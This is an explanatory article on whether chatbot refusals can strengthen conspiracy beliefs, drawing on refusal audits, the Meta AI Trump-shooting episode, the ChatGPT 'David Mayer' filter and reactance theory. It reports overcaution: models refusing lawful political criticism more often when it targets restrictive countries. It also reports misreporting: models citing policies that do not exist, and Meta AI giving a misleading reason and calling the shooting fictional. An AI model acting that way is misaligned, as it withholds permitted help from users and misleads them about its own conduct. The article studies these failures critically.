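# How AI refusals can strengthen the beliefs they were meant to avoid engaging

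## What a refusal is and how it could strengthen a belief

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. A chatbot usually tries to do what the person asks. A refusal is a reply in which it declines to do so because of policy, safety or a lack of knowledge.

The case for refusing to answer questions about a conspiracy theory or another contested claim is that a chatbot that doesn't discuss the claim cannot spread a falsehood or invent details that support it. But people also draw conclusions from refusals. Someone who asks whether a company covered up a disaster and is told "I can't answer that" may come away thinking there was something to cover up. It is also quite possible that the person doesn't care, or gets annoyed and forgets the exchange. Only experiments can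 settle which of these happens, and interpreting them requires knowing what kinds of refusal there are and what a refusal might change.

### Why chatbots refuse

Some refusals come from safety rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, forbids detailed instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs, and neither users nor outside developers can switch that rule off. Other refusals come from company policy more broadly. OpenAI also forbids political messages that target a particular person's vulnerabilities, so its chatbot should decline to write a letter that uses a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though it may offer an untargeted letter instead. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives its models supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity.

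A chatbot may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a chatbot should decline whenever it would otherwise be wrong. Wrong answers are more likely with fast-moving news, because a model's training text stops at some date and the facts may still be changing. This can also be when people most want to ask. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives for days. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a week, half of a representative US sample had heard the claim that the shooting was staged, and 11% believed it.

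From the outside these reasons are hard to tell apart. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked inside models with 213 sets of contrasting examples and found that refusals from ignorance and refusals from safety policy begin with much the same internal signal. Features that distinguish the grounds appear mainly in the later stages of processing. The resulting replies look similar, and many of them give no grounds at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals that came back, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited inability. (Requests for help with violent crime are a long way from questions about a conspiracy theory, so the shares may well differ there.)

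Much of this behaviour comes from training, but companies also shape it with system prompts and filters. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company intends them to have. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company or an outside developer places ahead of the conversation, and it can add to or change what training produced. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that these prompts may change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its own while other labs keep theirs private. Filters are separate software that can stop a request or a reply. In tests by Li and colleagues, a safety filter blocked 2% of requests before any reply from the model appeared.

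A refusal can also be a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. The Spec strongly discourages refusals on contested topics, and OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". A refusal may therefore come from a deliberate rule, a gap in the model's knowledge, a developer's instruction or a training failure, and users often can't tell which from the wording.

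### Five kinds of reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies by how much information they give and how openly they withhold the rest. Suppose a user asks about an invented event: "Did the power company start the Harlow Ridge fire on purpose?"

| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines, with no reason and no alternative | "I can't answer that." |
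| Explained refusal | Declines and states a reason | "I can't answer that, because I have no reliable information on the cause." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers a related topic, a source or a search engine | "I can't discuss the cause, but the state fire agency posts updates." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and withholds specifics, without saying that it refuses | "Wildfires have many causes, including lightning, campfires and power lines." |
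| Full compliance | Answers the question | "No evidence points to arson. Investigators found a line that fell in high wind." |

Full compliance can include disagreeing with the user. When someone asks whether a conspiracy theory is true, a full answer may well be a rebuttal, which affects what a refusal should be compared with. When a chatbot complies only partially, the user may never notice that it held anything back. Both effects are guesses, but a user who doesn't notice should feel less anger or suspicion than after an open refusal, while one who does might find the evasion more suspicious than an open "no".

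An "explained refusal" can give any of several reasons, and users could react to them very differently. Li and colleagues sort these reasons by where they place responsibility. "I don't have that information" places it on the chatbot's limits, "my guidelines don't allow me to discuss this" on a company, and "it would be wrong to spread such an accusation" partly on the user for asking. To a person who already suspects that powerful people are hiding something, the mention of guidelines points to someone who decided to withhold the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users distrust the model or just rephrase the request, but they studied only the models' replies, not users' reactions.

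### From refusal to belief

For a refusal to leave someone more convinced, several things have to happen in turn:

refusal → the user's reading of it → an emotional or inferential response → the next source consulted → belief afterwards

How a person interprets a refusal comes first, because the same words can look like ignorance, caution, a corporate rule or a cover-up. There is some evidence against caution, the interpretation designers might hope for. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 participants rated a chatbot's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. Apparently, they did not take its refusals as a sign that its other answers were more reliable. The experimenters left politics and religion out of the questions, so the result cannot show how people interpret a refusal on a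 charged topic.

A refusal may prompt a feeling, an inference or both. The feeling is mainly reactance, the motive to restore a freedom that seems under threat. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots word their feedback, reports something close to it in one participant's complaint that the chatbot "was not doing what I asked it to do". The inference is that the refusal is itself a clue, which can be reasonable. OpenAI warns that a determined user could guess at confidential instructions and take a refusal as confirmation of a correct guess, so in such cases it has the model answer as though it did not have the information. The model does have confidential information in those cases, but a chatbot that declines to discuss a fire usually has no secret information about it.

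*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chat logs, describes some students who rewrote a refused request and carried on, and others who left, including one who replied with a single insult and ended the conversation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop. But chat logs don't show what users do after the chat ends, and the interesting step may come then, on a search engine, a forum or another chatbot. The refusal might even lead to a weaker belief if the user next finds a careful news report, or to a stronger one if they find a video by a believer.

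Users can skip the fourth step and go straight from "they won't tell me" to "so it's true". But some users drop out at every step. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of users read a refusal as deliberate withholding, a quarter of those take it as a sign that the claim is true, and half of these then find something that seems to confirm it. Then 5% of users would end up more convinced by this route. The true figures could be far higher among people who already believe the claim, and close to zero for everybody else.

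### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Dissatisfaction is a poor opinion of the reply. Reactance is the anger and negative thoughts people have when a freedom is threatened. Suspicion of suppression is the conclusion that someone is withholding the answer because it is true or would damage somebody powerful. Belief change is a shift in how likely the user thinks the claim is to be true. Psychologists call this shift a boomerang effect when it is the opposite of what the refusal was meant to achieve.

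Ruth, an invented user, has heard the story about the Harlow Ridge fire. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), she would rate it 30. She asks the chatbot about it and gets a direct refusal. She is dissatisfied and gives the reply one star out of five. She also shows reactance, because she resents a machine deciding what she may ask about, types something rude and tries the question again in other words. Then it occurs to her that the chatbot's maker may be protecting the power company, which has a lot of lawyers, so she suspects suppression as well. But she thinks such a company would want a false accusation kept quiet just as much as a true one. She therefore doesn't treat the refusal as evidence about the fire, and when a researcher asks her again, she still says 30.

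A small change in Ruth's assumptions would be enough to move her belief. If she thought that companies ignore false rumours and silence only true ones, the same refusal would raise her belief above 30. So the first three outcomes make a rise in belief more plausible but are not themselves a rise, and a survey showing that users are frustrated does not establish that they are more convinced.

### Belief in what?

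"Belief" and "trust" also need a stated object. A refusal might change a user's belief in the refused claim, her trust in the chatbot, or her belief that the chatbot's maker censors its answers. Ruth could easily come to trust the chatbot less and firmly believe that its maker censors its answers, without changing her mind about the fire.

Researchers can measure these separately, and some have done so in related experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants rated their belief in the topic and their general trust in AI before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. One belief can also change without a clear change in a related one. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's conspiracy theories about the assassination attempt on Trump. Belief in the theories fell by about 7 points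 on a 100-point scale compared with a group that chatted about something unrelated, but trust in the official explanation did not clearly rise (the estimate was 2.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero). They suggest that there may have been no clear official explanation to trust at the time.

The belief that a model's maker censors a topic can also be correct. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes a test that removes the political content from a request and checks whether the model still refuses. If refusals drop, the political content probably triggered them, rather than any danger in the request. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, declined questions that are sensitive in China but answered ones that are sensitive in France. A user who concludes from such a refusal that somebody is censoring the topic has reasoned well,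 but the censorship doesn't show whether any particular claim about the topic is true.

### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is that refusals be assigned at random. Ordinary chat logs can't show whether refusals strengthen beliefs, because people who get refusals may already differ from people who get answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), for example, proposes that chatbots answer good-faith questions about conspiracy theories and refuse bad-faith ones, such as a question about what "the elites" are hiding by suppressing a theory. A chatbot built on that plan would mostly refuse people who already think that someone is suppressing the truth. The users it refused would therefore hold stronger beliefs than the users it answered, even if the refusals had no effect.

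A test also needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can change the conclusion. Suppose a full answer with evidence lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 7 points and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The refused group then finishes 7 points above the answered group, even though no refused user became more convinced. For a company deciding whether to refuse or answer, this is still the more useful comparison, but it doesn't show that refusals strengthen belief. To test that, the refused group can be compared with people who talk to the chatbot about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues included a group like this in both of their experiments (472 and 1,042 people), along with a group that read a plain list of facts.

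Measuring belief both before and after shows whether people moved up from where they started and makes small effects easier to detect, although with random assignment the later rating alone would be enough to compare the groups. The effect will probably be small. If one user in twenty rises by 20 points and the rest don't change, the average rises by one point. Judging from the results in Costello and colleagues, people's starting ratings of their own theories had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much spread, a simple comparison of final ratings needs roughly 6,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, though adjusting for the starting ratings reduces that number, perhaps by a lot. An experiment with a few hundred people could miss the effect unless it recruited the users most likely to show it.

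The timing of the rating matters for a similar reason. A rating taken a minute after the refusal can reflect what the user inferred from the refusal itself, but not what they find by searching that evening. A test of the whole chain would have to let people search, record which sources they visit, and ask them again later.

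## What chatbots refuse, and two refusals read as cover-ups

How much refusals matter depends partly on how often people run into them. Chatbots seem to rarely refuse questions about conspiracy theories, unless the theory concerns recent politics. They refuse more often when someone wants help criticising a government, and certain Chinese models refuse very often when asked about Chinese politics. The reasons chatbots give for refusing are also often wrong. This mattered in July 2024, when Meta's assistant would not discuss the shooting of Donald Trump, and a few months later, when ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". People read both refusals as cover-ups.

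### Questions about conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put scripted questions to seven chat systems and coded the replies. The systems were ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok-2 Mini in both its normal mode and a jokey "Fun Mode". The replies date from November 2024, so the models are old.

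The researchers wrote the questions in the voice of a "casually curious" person who has, say, seen a meme and wants to know more. Some questions were neutral, such as why people think Trump staged the attempt on his life. Others assumed a theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). Five of the nine theories were old: that aircraft trails contain harmful chemicals, that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the Kennedy assassination, that the US government was complicit in the September 11 attacks, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and that there is a plot to replace white populations (the "Great Replacement"). Four were new at the time: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets, that Trump had staged the attempt on his life, and that he had rigged the 2024 election.

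Mostly the chatbots argued. They described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. Questions that took the theory for granted drew a factual rebuttal slightly more often than neutral ones did (78% against 73%), and the rate at which chatbots avoided answering barely differed. So the chatbots did not turn away people who sounded like believers, at least on the first question. (FitzGerald and colleagues never asked a follow-up, which a real believer probably would.)

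The chatbots responded most firmly to theories about race and religion. The Great Replacement and the story about Haitian immigrants drew open disapproval more often than the other theories, and a question claiming that Jewish elites want white people to die out drew especially strong disapproval overall. Even Grok's Fun Mode, which gave both sides of nearly everything, did not give both sides when questions blamed Israel for September 11. The two coders agreed less about disapproval than about other features of the replies, so these details are somewhat uncertain.

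The chatbots were much less strict about the Kennedy assassination. They tended not to take a position, presented CIA and Mafia involvement as possibilities alongside the official findings, and sometimes recommended books and documentaries by conspiracy theorists. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute this partly to open questions about the assassination. They also suspect that companies guard most carefully against replies that would cause a public scandal. That is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the companies' instructions and could only guess from the outputs.

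Strong guardrails in this audit therefore mostly meant rebuttals, and only Gemini often refused. It gave one of three nearly identical stock replies to 36 questions, saying that it couldn't help right now, that work on how it discusses elections and politics was still going on, and that the user could try Google Search. The size of the coders' samples implies about 90 questions per system, so Gemini refused roughly 40% of them. The reason it gave was honest as far as anyone can tell. The refusals also seem to have come from a general rule about elections and politics rather than one about conspiracy theories. Such a rule blocks questions about the newest political rumours, which people have had the least time to find good information about, but allows questions about chemicals in aircraft trails.

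FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that bluntly shutting down a user's questions may be nearly as damaging as endorsing the theory. They did not test this on users. They cite older research in which corrections seemed to entrench the beliefs they targeted, but that research covers fact-checks, not refusals. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the effect as disputed. They also have a more concrete worry, that a user who gets nothing from Gemini might ask Grok instead. In November 2024, that would have left the user worse off. Asked where to find out more about September 11 as an inside job, Grok's Fun Mode named two organisations that promote the idea, though it added that experts dispute their claims.

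### Requests to criticise a government

More recent figures come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a group of outside experts who rule on what people may post on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. That March, its researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, and two were for material that justified violence or joked about it.

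The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising their leaders or institutions. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or largely don't enforce them. The researchers made each request five times and got 13,524 usable replies.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
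|---|---|---|
| Flyer or limerick criticising the target | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism show a gap. It is unlikely to be chance, though with ten places in the sample its size is quite uncertain: the Oversight Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. Models also differed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused at about the same rate for both, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none at all. (For some models the Board's text and one of its tables give different rates, so small differences between models don't mean much.)

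The researchers sent all of these prompts from an Australian internet address. Someone in Brisbane organising a lawful protest about Saudi Arabia would therefore get less help than someone organising one about the United States, even though Saudi law applies to neither.

The stated reasons for refusing matter more here than the rates. Some replies were direct refusals, and Llama 4 Maverick often said only "I can't help with that." Others cited a law, as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand because of the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. Still others cited policies that, as far as the Board could tell, do not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, saying it couldn't target specific world leaders "regardless of country", but it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King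 Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying it doesn't produce content attacking world leaders, but it made every such flyer against the leaders of the five permissive places.

A model generates its stated reason for refusing the same way it generates everything else, by producing text that fits. The Board warns that these reasons are not a reliable account of why the model refused. Readers may naturally take the stated reason for a lie by the company, even though there may be no policy behind the refusal. The Board could not identify the cause, which might be something the models picked up from their training text, a side effect of later training, a deliberate restriction, or a mixture.

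Taiwan is a reason not to read too much into the pattern. It strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Perhaps the models learned from their training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject because of China. A user who concluded from these refusals that Taiwan bans criticism of its government would be wrong.

The Board wants companies to give users "a clear and specific notice" when a law, a company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or changes an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish how they respond to demands that conflict with human rights law, and look for restrictions that their models have learned by accident. Since 2024, following a recommendation from the Board, Meta has told users when it removes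 their posts because of a government request.

This is harder to do for a chatbot. When Meta removes a post, it has made a decision and usually has some record of it. There is no such record when a model has learned a vague tendency to avoid the topic of the Thai king, and if the model writes the notice itself, the notice could be made up, like the policy about world leaders. If a filter or a written rule caused the refusal, separate software could report which one. In other cases, an honest notice would say something like "we don't know why the model declined", which may not reassure anybody.

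The audit has two limits as evidence about ordinary users. The researchers tested the underlying models in English, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off and an instruction to do exactly what the user asks, so a chatbot app could refuse more or less often. Also, a chatbot that refuses to write a flyer about a crown prince withholds no facts about him, though the person who asked may well decide that the company is protecting him.

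### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) audited models for withheld facts. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. Many of the questions concerned things the Chinese government is known to have censored. Pan and Xu took them from earlier studies of censored social media posts, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked each model each question 100 times, in a new conversation each time.

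When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2, each refused at most 3% of the time.

China's rules are an obvious explanation. Since August 2023 they have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public. Pan and Xu also checked several other explanations. If the only cause were that sensitive material had been removed from Chinese training text, the same model should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse somewhat less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general, they should also have refused harmless questions, but the gap mostly closed on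 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, came out before the rules took effect, which also fits the idea that the rules cause refusals, though it is only one model.

Pan and Xu say their study is observational and doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals. Still, when a government publicly orders companies to restrict certain content and their models then decline to discuss that content, censorship is by far the best explanation, and a user who suspects it is often right.

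Wrong answers were a worse problem than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Someone who didn't already know the facts would have no reason to doubt either reply, while an open refusal at least shows that something is missing.

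People also use more than one chatbot. Someone who has learned from DeepSeek that "I can't discuss that" means censorship might easily make the understandable mistake of assuming the same about a chatbot that declines for more ordinary reasons. These audits didn't measure whether people do this.

### Meta's assistant and the shooting of Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Within a week, a rumour that the shooting was staged had spread widely, and other rumours were circulating. Meta had to decide what Meta AI, the chatbot built into its widely used apps, should say about the shooting.

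Meta programmed its AI assistant not to answer questions about the shooting and to give a generic reply saying it couldn't provide any information. Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, explained why on 30 July in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. He wrote that chatbots are unreliable about breaking news, and that the early reports of the shooting were full of confusion, conflicting information and "outright conspiracy theories", including claims that it never happened.

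This was a reasonable worry, because a chatbot that answered could get the facts wrong. Business Insider tested ChatGPT, which had no such block, and ChatGPT said there were no credible reports that anyone had nearly assassinated Trump in Butler, as Širovnik (2024) recounts for the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts.

The problem became public about two weeks later. Cercone and Swann (2024), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe a screenshot that an X user posted on 28 July. Someone had asked Meta AI about the assassination attempt, and it said that it couldn't help and that it didn't always have the most up-to-date information. When the same person then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, it gave a long, detailed answer.

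Harris announced her campaign on 21 July, eight days after the shooting, so a chatbot that could describe her campaign could not have lacked information about the shooting merely because the event was too recent. The generic reason was misleading, and the user exposed this with one more question.

In another screenshot, someone asked Meta AI to explain the difference. It replied that the assassination attempt was "a fictional event", whereas the Harris campaign was real. Meta had stopped the assistant from answering questions about the shooting partly because people were claiming that it hadn't happened, and the assistant was making the same claim. Kaplan called such replies hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and said they had occurred in a small number of cases.

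Accusations followed quickly. One user wrote that Mark Zuckerberg was working with Google to erase the assassination attempt from history. A post with a screenshot of Meta AI's incomplete answer got more than 75,000 views, according to Širovnik, and another post complaining of "suppression and cover-up" got 2.7 million. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee, which is part of Congress and unrelated to the Oversight Board, asked Meta for all its internal policies on how it designs, reviews and updates the chatbot, according to the committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship*. Meta told the committee that it had configured the chatbot to avoid answering, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Oversight Committee investigating Google and Facebook for possible 'censorship'*.

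Besides the refusal, two other things went wrong in the same fortnight. Google's search box failed to suggest the assassination attempt as people typed it, because old protections against suggestions about political violence were still running. Facebook put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump raising his fist, because it confused the photograph with a doctored version. On 30 July Trump told his supporters to "GO AFTER" Meta and Google. Roytburg (2024), in *Trump tells his supporters to 'GO AFTER' Google and Meta*, traces Trump's complaint to the photograph and the search box, and doesn't mention the chatbot. Without those two errors, the screenshots might have got far less attention.

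As far as the posts show, the refusal encouraged the belief that Meta was hiding the event to help Harris. It probably didn't lead the accusers to think Trump had staged the shooting, since many of them supported him and were angry because they thought the shooting was real and important. They were close to the truth in saying that Meta was hiding the event, since it had deliberately blocked the topic. But there is no evidence that it did so to help Harris, and experts told Cercone and Swann that they didn't believe the companies were intentionally favouring a candidate. Kaplan also denied bias, but conceded that he could see why people got that impression and that Meta should have updated the replies sooner.

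### ChatGPT and "David Mayer"

On the last weekend of November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot could not output the name "David Mayer". When asked who David Mayer was, it would begin to answer, delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). The chat then ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error.

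The model itself could apparently produce the name. The technology site Ars Technica attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) points out in *3rd December 2024* that software developers who accessed OpenAI's models directly, rather than through the ChatGPT app, did not have this problem.

But users saw only an error message that gave no reason, and the name could belong to many people. Five threads on the subject appeared on Reddit's r/conspiracy forum, where many posters decided that the name must refer to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family that antisemitic conspiracy theorists have long claimed controls the world.

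ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", as The Wall Street Journal notes, and this counted against the theory. Rothschild also told the Guardian that he hadn't asked anyone to remove his name from ChatGPT, and said conspiracy theories were driving the speculation.

Meanwhile users had found other names that triggered the error, and these suggested a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had blocked some names to stop its chatbot from defaming people. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely said the police had arrested him for bribery. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had complained that it invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Fear of defamation doesn't explain every name, however. The Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain was also on the list, and he said he had never asked to be and didn't know why he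 was.

OpenAI at first said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could say the name again, but several other names still caused the error, and OpenAI would not discuss individual cases.

ChatGPT couldn't explain what had happened either. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that, when asked about the earlier block, it offered "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible reasons. *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a New York Times story syndicated in Deccan Herald, reports that ChatGPT told the Times reporter it wasn't sure what had happened and could normally mention any name. The model had no record of what the filter had done, so its explanations were as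 much guesswork as those on Reddit, even though they came from the system people were asking about.

The same New York Times story describes another man who might be the David Mayer in question, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias, so the professor spent his last years dealing with blocked payments and ruined travel plans, and trying to get his name off a list. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this had anything to do with the error. If it did, the "powerful man" whose secrets ChatGPT was supposedly guarding was this 94-year-old professor.

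In this case nobody had asked about a conspiracy theory. The refusal came first, and people then used an existing theory to explain it. The case is therefore a poor example of a refusal strengthening belief in the thing refused. It better illustrates how little a refusal needs to contain for people to read a conspiracy into it, since some people connected the Rothschilds to a reply that made no claim, gave no reason and identified no one.

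Other users drew more modest conclusions. One wrote that ChatGPT would be "highly controlled to protect the interests of those with the ways and means". This was partly right, since OpenAI evidently did block certain people's names, although one of them was a minor Australian mayor, who hardly belongs to a ruling elite. As with Meta, the people who suspected that somebody had deliberately restricted the chatbot had good grounds, but they went wrong when they named the culprit and the motive.

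### What the two cases can't settle

Both cases show that some people who meet a refusal publicly accuse the company of suppression. They provide very little evidence about how many people do so, or whether the refusal made anyone more convinced.

Complaints on X don't show how most people reacted to a refusal. Suppose that Meta AI refused to discuss the shooting with a million people (an invented figure) and that a thousand of them complained on X. That would be enough for a week of news stories, but only 0.1% of the people refused would have complained. The rest might have shrugged or been quietly suspicious. View counts are especially misleading. The "cover-up" post had 2.7 million views, but most of those viewers had presumably never asked Meta AI anything, and a view doesn't mean agreement. If the post did persuade them, it would have done so through a screenshot of a refusal, which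 may be a more important route than being refused oneself.

Many of the accusers were also suspicious already. People who post on r/conspiracy tend to have views about the Rothschilds, and a lot of Trump's supporters thought technology companies were against them well before July 2024. Donald Trump Jr. wrote that Big Tech was trying to interfere in the election "AGAIN". For someone already sure of this, the refusal may have been a convenient new example. Some of the most vocal accusers had other motives too. Elon Musk, who accused Google of a "search ban" on Trump, had endorsed Trump and owned a competing platform.

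Neither case has a comparison group of people who got an answer, though Meta's case nearly had one. On 29 and 30 July, around the time the refusals were causing outrage, three members of PolitiFact's staff typed in the questions from the screenshots and all got a summary of what was known about the shooting. Nobody seems to have asked both the users who got answers and those who were refused whether Meta was hiding the event, and how likely it was that Trump had staged it. Comparing their responses would have given a very rough estimate of the refusal's effect, since Meta was changing the replies during those days and people who asked early may have differed from people who asked late.

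## Reactance to a blocked question

The angry posts about Meta AI and ChatGPT are roughly what reactance theory would predict. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, hoping to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them and why propaganda so often fails. Researchers have since run many experiments on it, mostly about advice and persuasion. These experiments give good reason to expect that refusals will annoy some people, but much less reason to expect that annoyance alone will change what they believe.

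### Brehm's four steps

*Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), divides reactance theory into four steps. A person believes she has some freedom, something threatens or removes it, she enters an unpleasant, energised state (the reactance itself), and she then tries to restore the freedom.

In reactance theory, a freedom is a belief about what one can do, think or feel. According to Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, a person has a freedom only if she knows about it and thinks she can act on it, so people don't feel reactance over a freedom they never thought they had. Someone who assumes that chatbots don't talk about politics shouldn't mind much when one declines, but the user who had just received a long answer about Kamala Harris's campaign had good reason to expect one about the shooting.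 This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that people's reactions depended mostly on whether a reply matched their expectations, and hardly at all on why they were asking.

A threat makes a freedom harder to exercise, while elimination makes it impossible to exercise. Advice is usually a threat, and a ban is an elimination. Even a favour can be a threat if it pressures the recipient to return it.

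The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the restricted thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who became underage when the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and then drank more, though a change in the law isn't a controlled experiment. People can also restore a freedom indirectly. They may like the forbidden thing more, watch or encourage others who do it, think worse of whoever imposed the restriction, or deny that their freedom is threatened. Those who try and fail to restore it may eventually give up, and their reactance then fades into something more like helplessness.

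### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. He also expected it to be stronger when the person has no other way of meeting the same need, and when a larger share of their freedoms is at risk. Rosenberg and colleagues say that researchers have done little to test either of these last two ideas. There is better evidence that severe threats and an obvious intention to persuade increase reactance.

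A restriction may also be worse if it implies that more will follow. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this on female students at Duke University. Each student expected to write five short essays and believed that a partner would choose which side of an issue they would both argue. She got a note, supposedly from the partner. In the control group, the note said that the partner would prefer a certain side, if that was all right. In the other two groups, it simply announced the decision. One of these groups expected the partner to decide only on this essay, and the other expected her to decide on all five.

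The experimenters wrote the notes so that every student had to argue for the side she already favoured. They then measured her opinion again, before she wrote anything:

| Group | Average change on a 31-point scale | Students who moved away from their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Partner asked politely | 1.4 points towards own side | 30% |
| Partner decided, one essay | 0.3 points away | 43% |
| Partner decided, all five essays | 4.2 points away | 63% |

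The theory predicts this result, odd as it is for people to back away from their own opinion because somebody ordered them to defend it. The result may not be reliable, because each group had only 30 students and the difference between the control group and the one-essay group could easily be chance. Eyres (1974) ran two further experiments with the same method for a master's thesis. The main analysis of the first did not support the idea that people move away from a threatening message, or that they move further when it implies more threats.

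If implied threats matter, the wording of a refusal could matter too. "I can't discuss elections" blocks hundreds of questions, including many the user hasn't thought of yet, compared with one for "I have no reliable information on the cause of this fire."

The effect of repeated refusals is less clear. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which people who are still angry about one restriction become overly sensitive to the next. They also describe a "decoy" effect, in which people vent their anger at one annoying message and then react less to another. If a chatbot refuses someone three times in a row, that person could be furious by the third refusal or no longer care.

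Two other findings may help predict which refusals annoy people most. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reviews research in which people made excuses for a restriction that was certain to take effect, but resented one that might not. Users can usually get around a chatbot's refusal by rephrasing the question or opening another app, so resentment seems more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues report an experiment in which controlling messages aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted no worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one. Perhaps a refusal in the confusing days after a shooting annoys people less than one about an old theory they have firm views on, though the reaction to Meta AI doesn't obviously support this guess.

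### Measuring reactance

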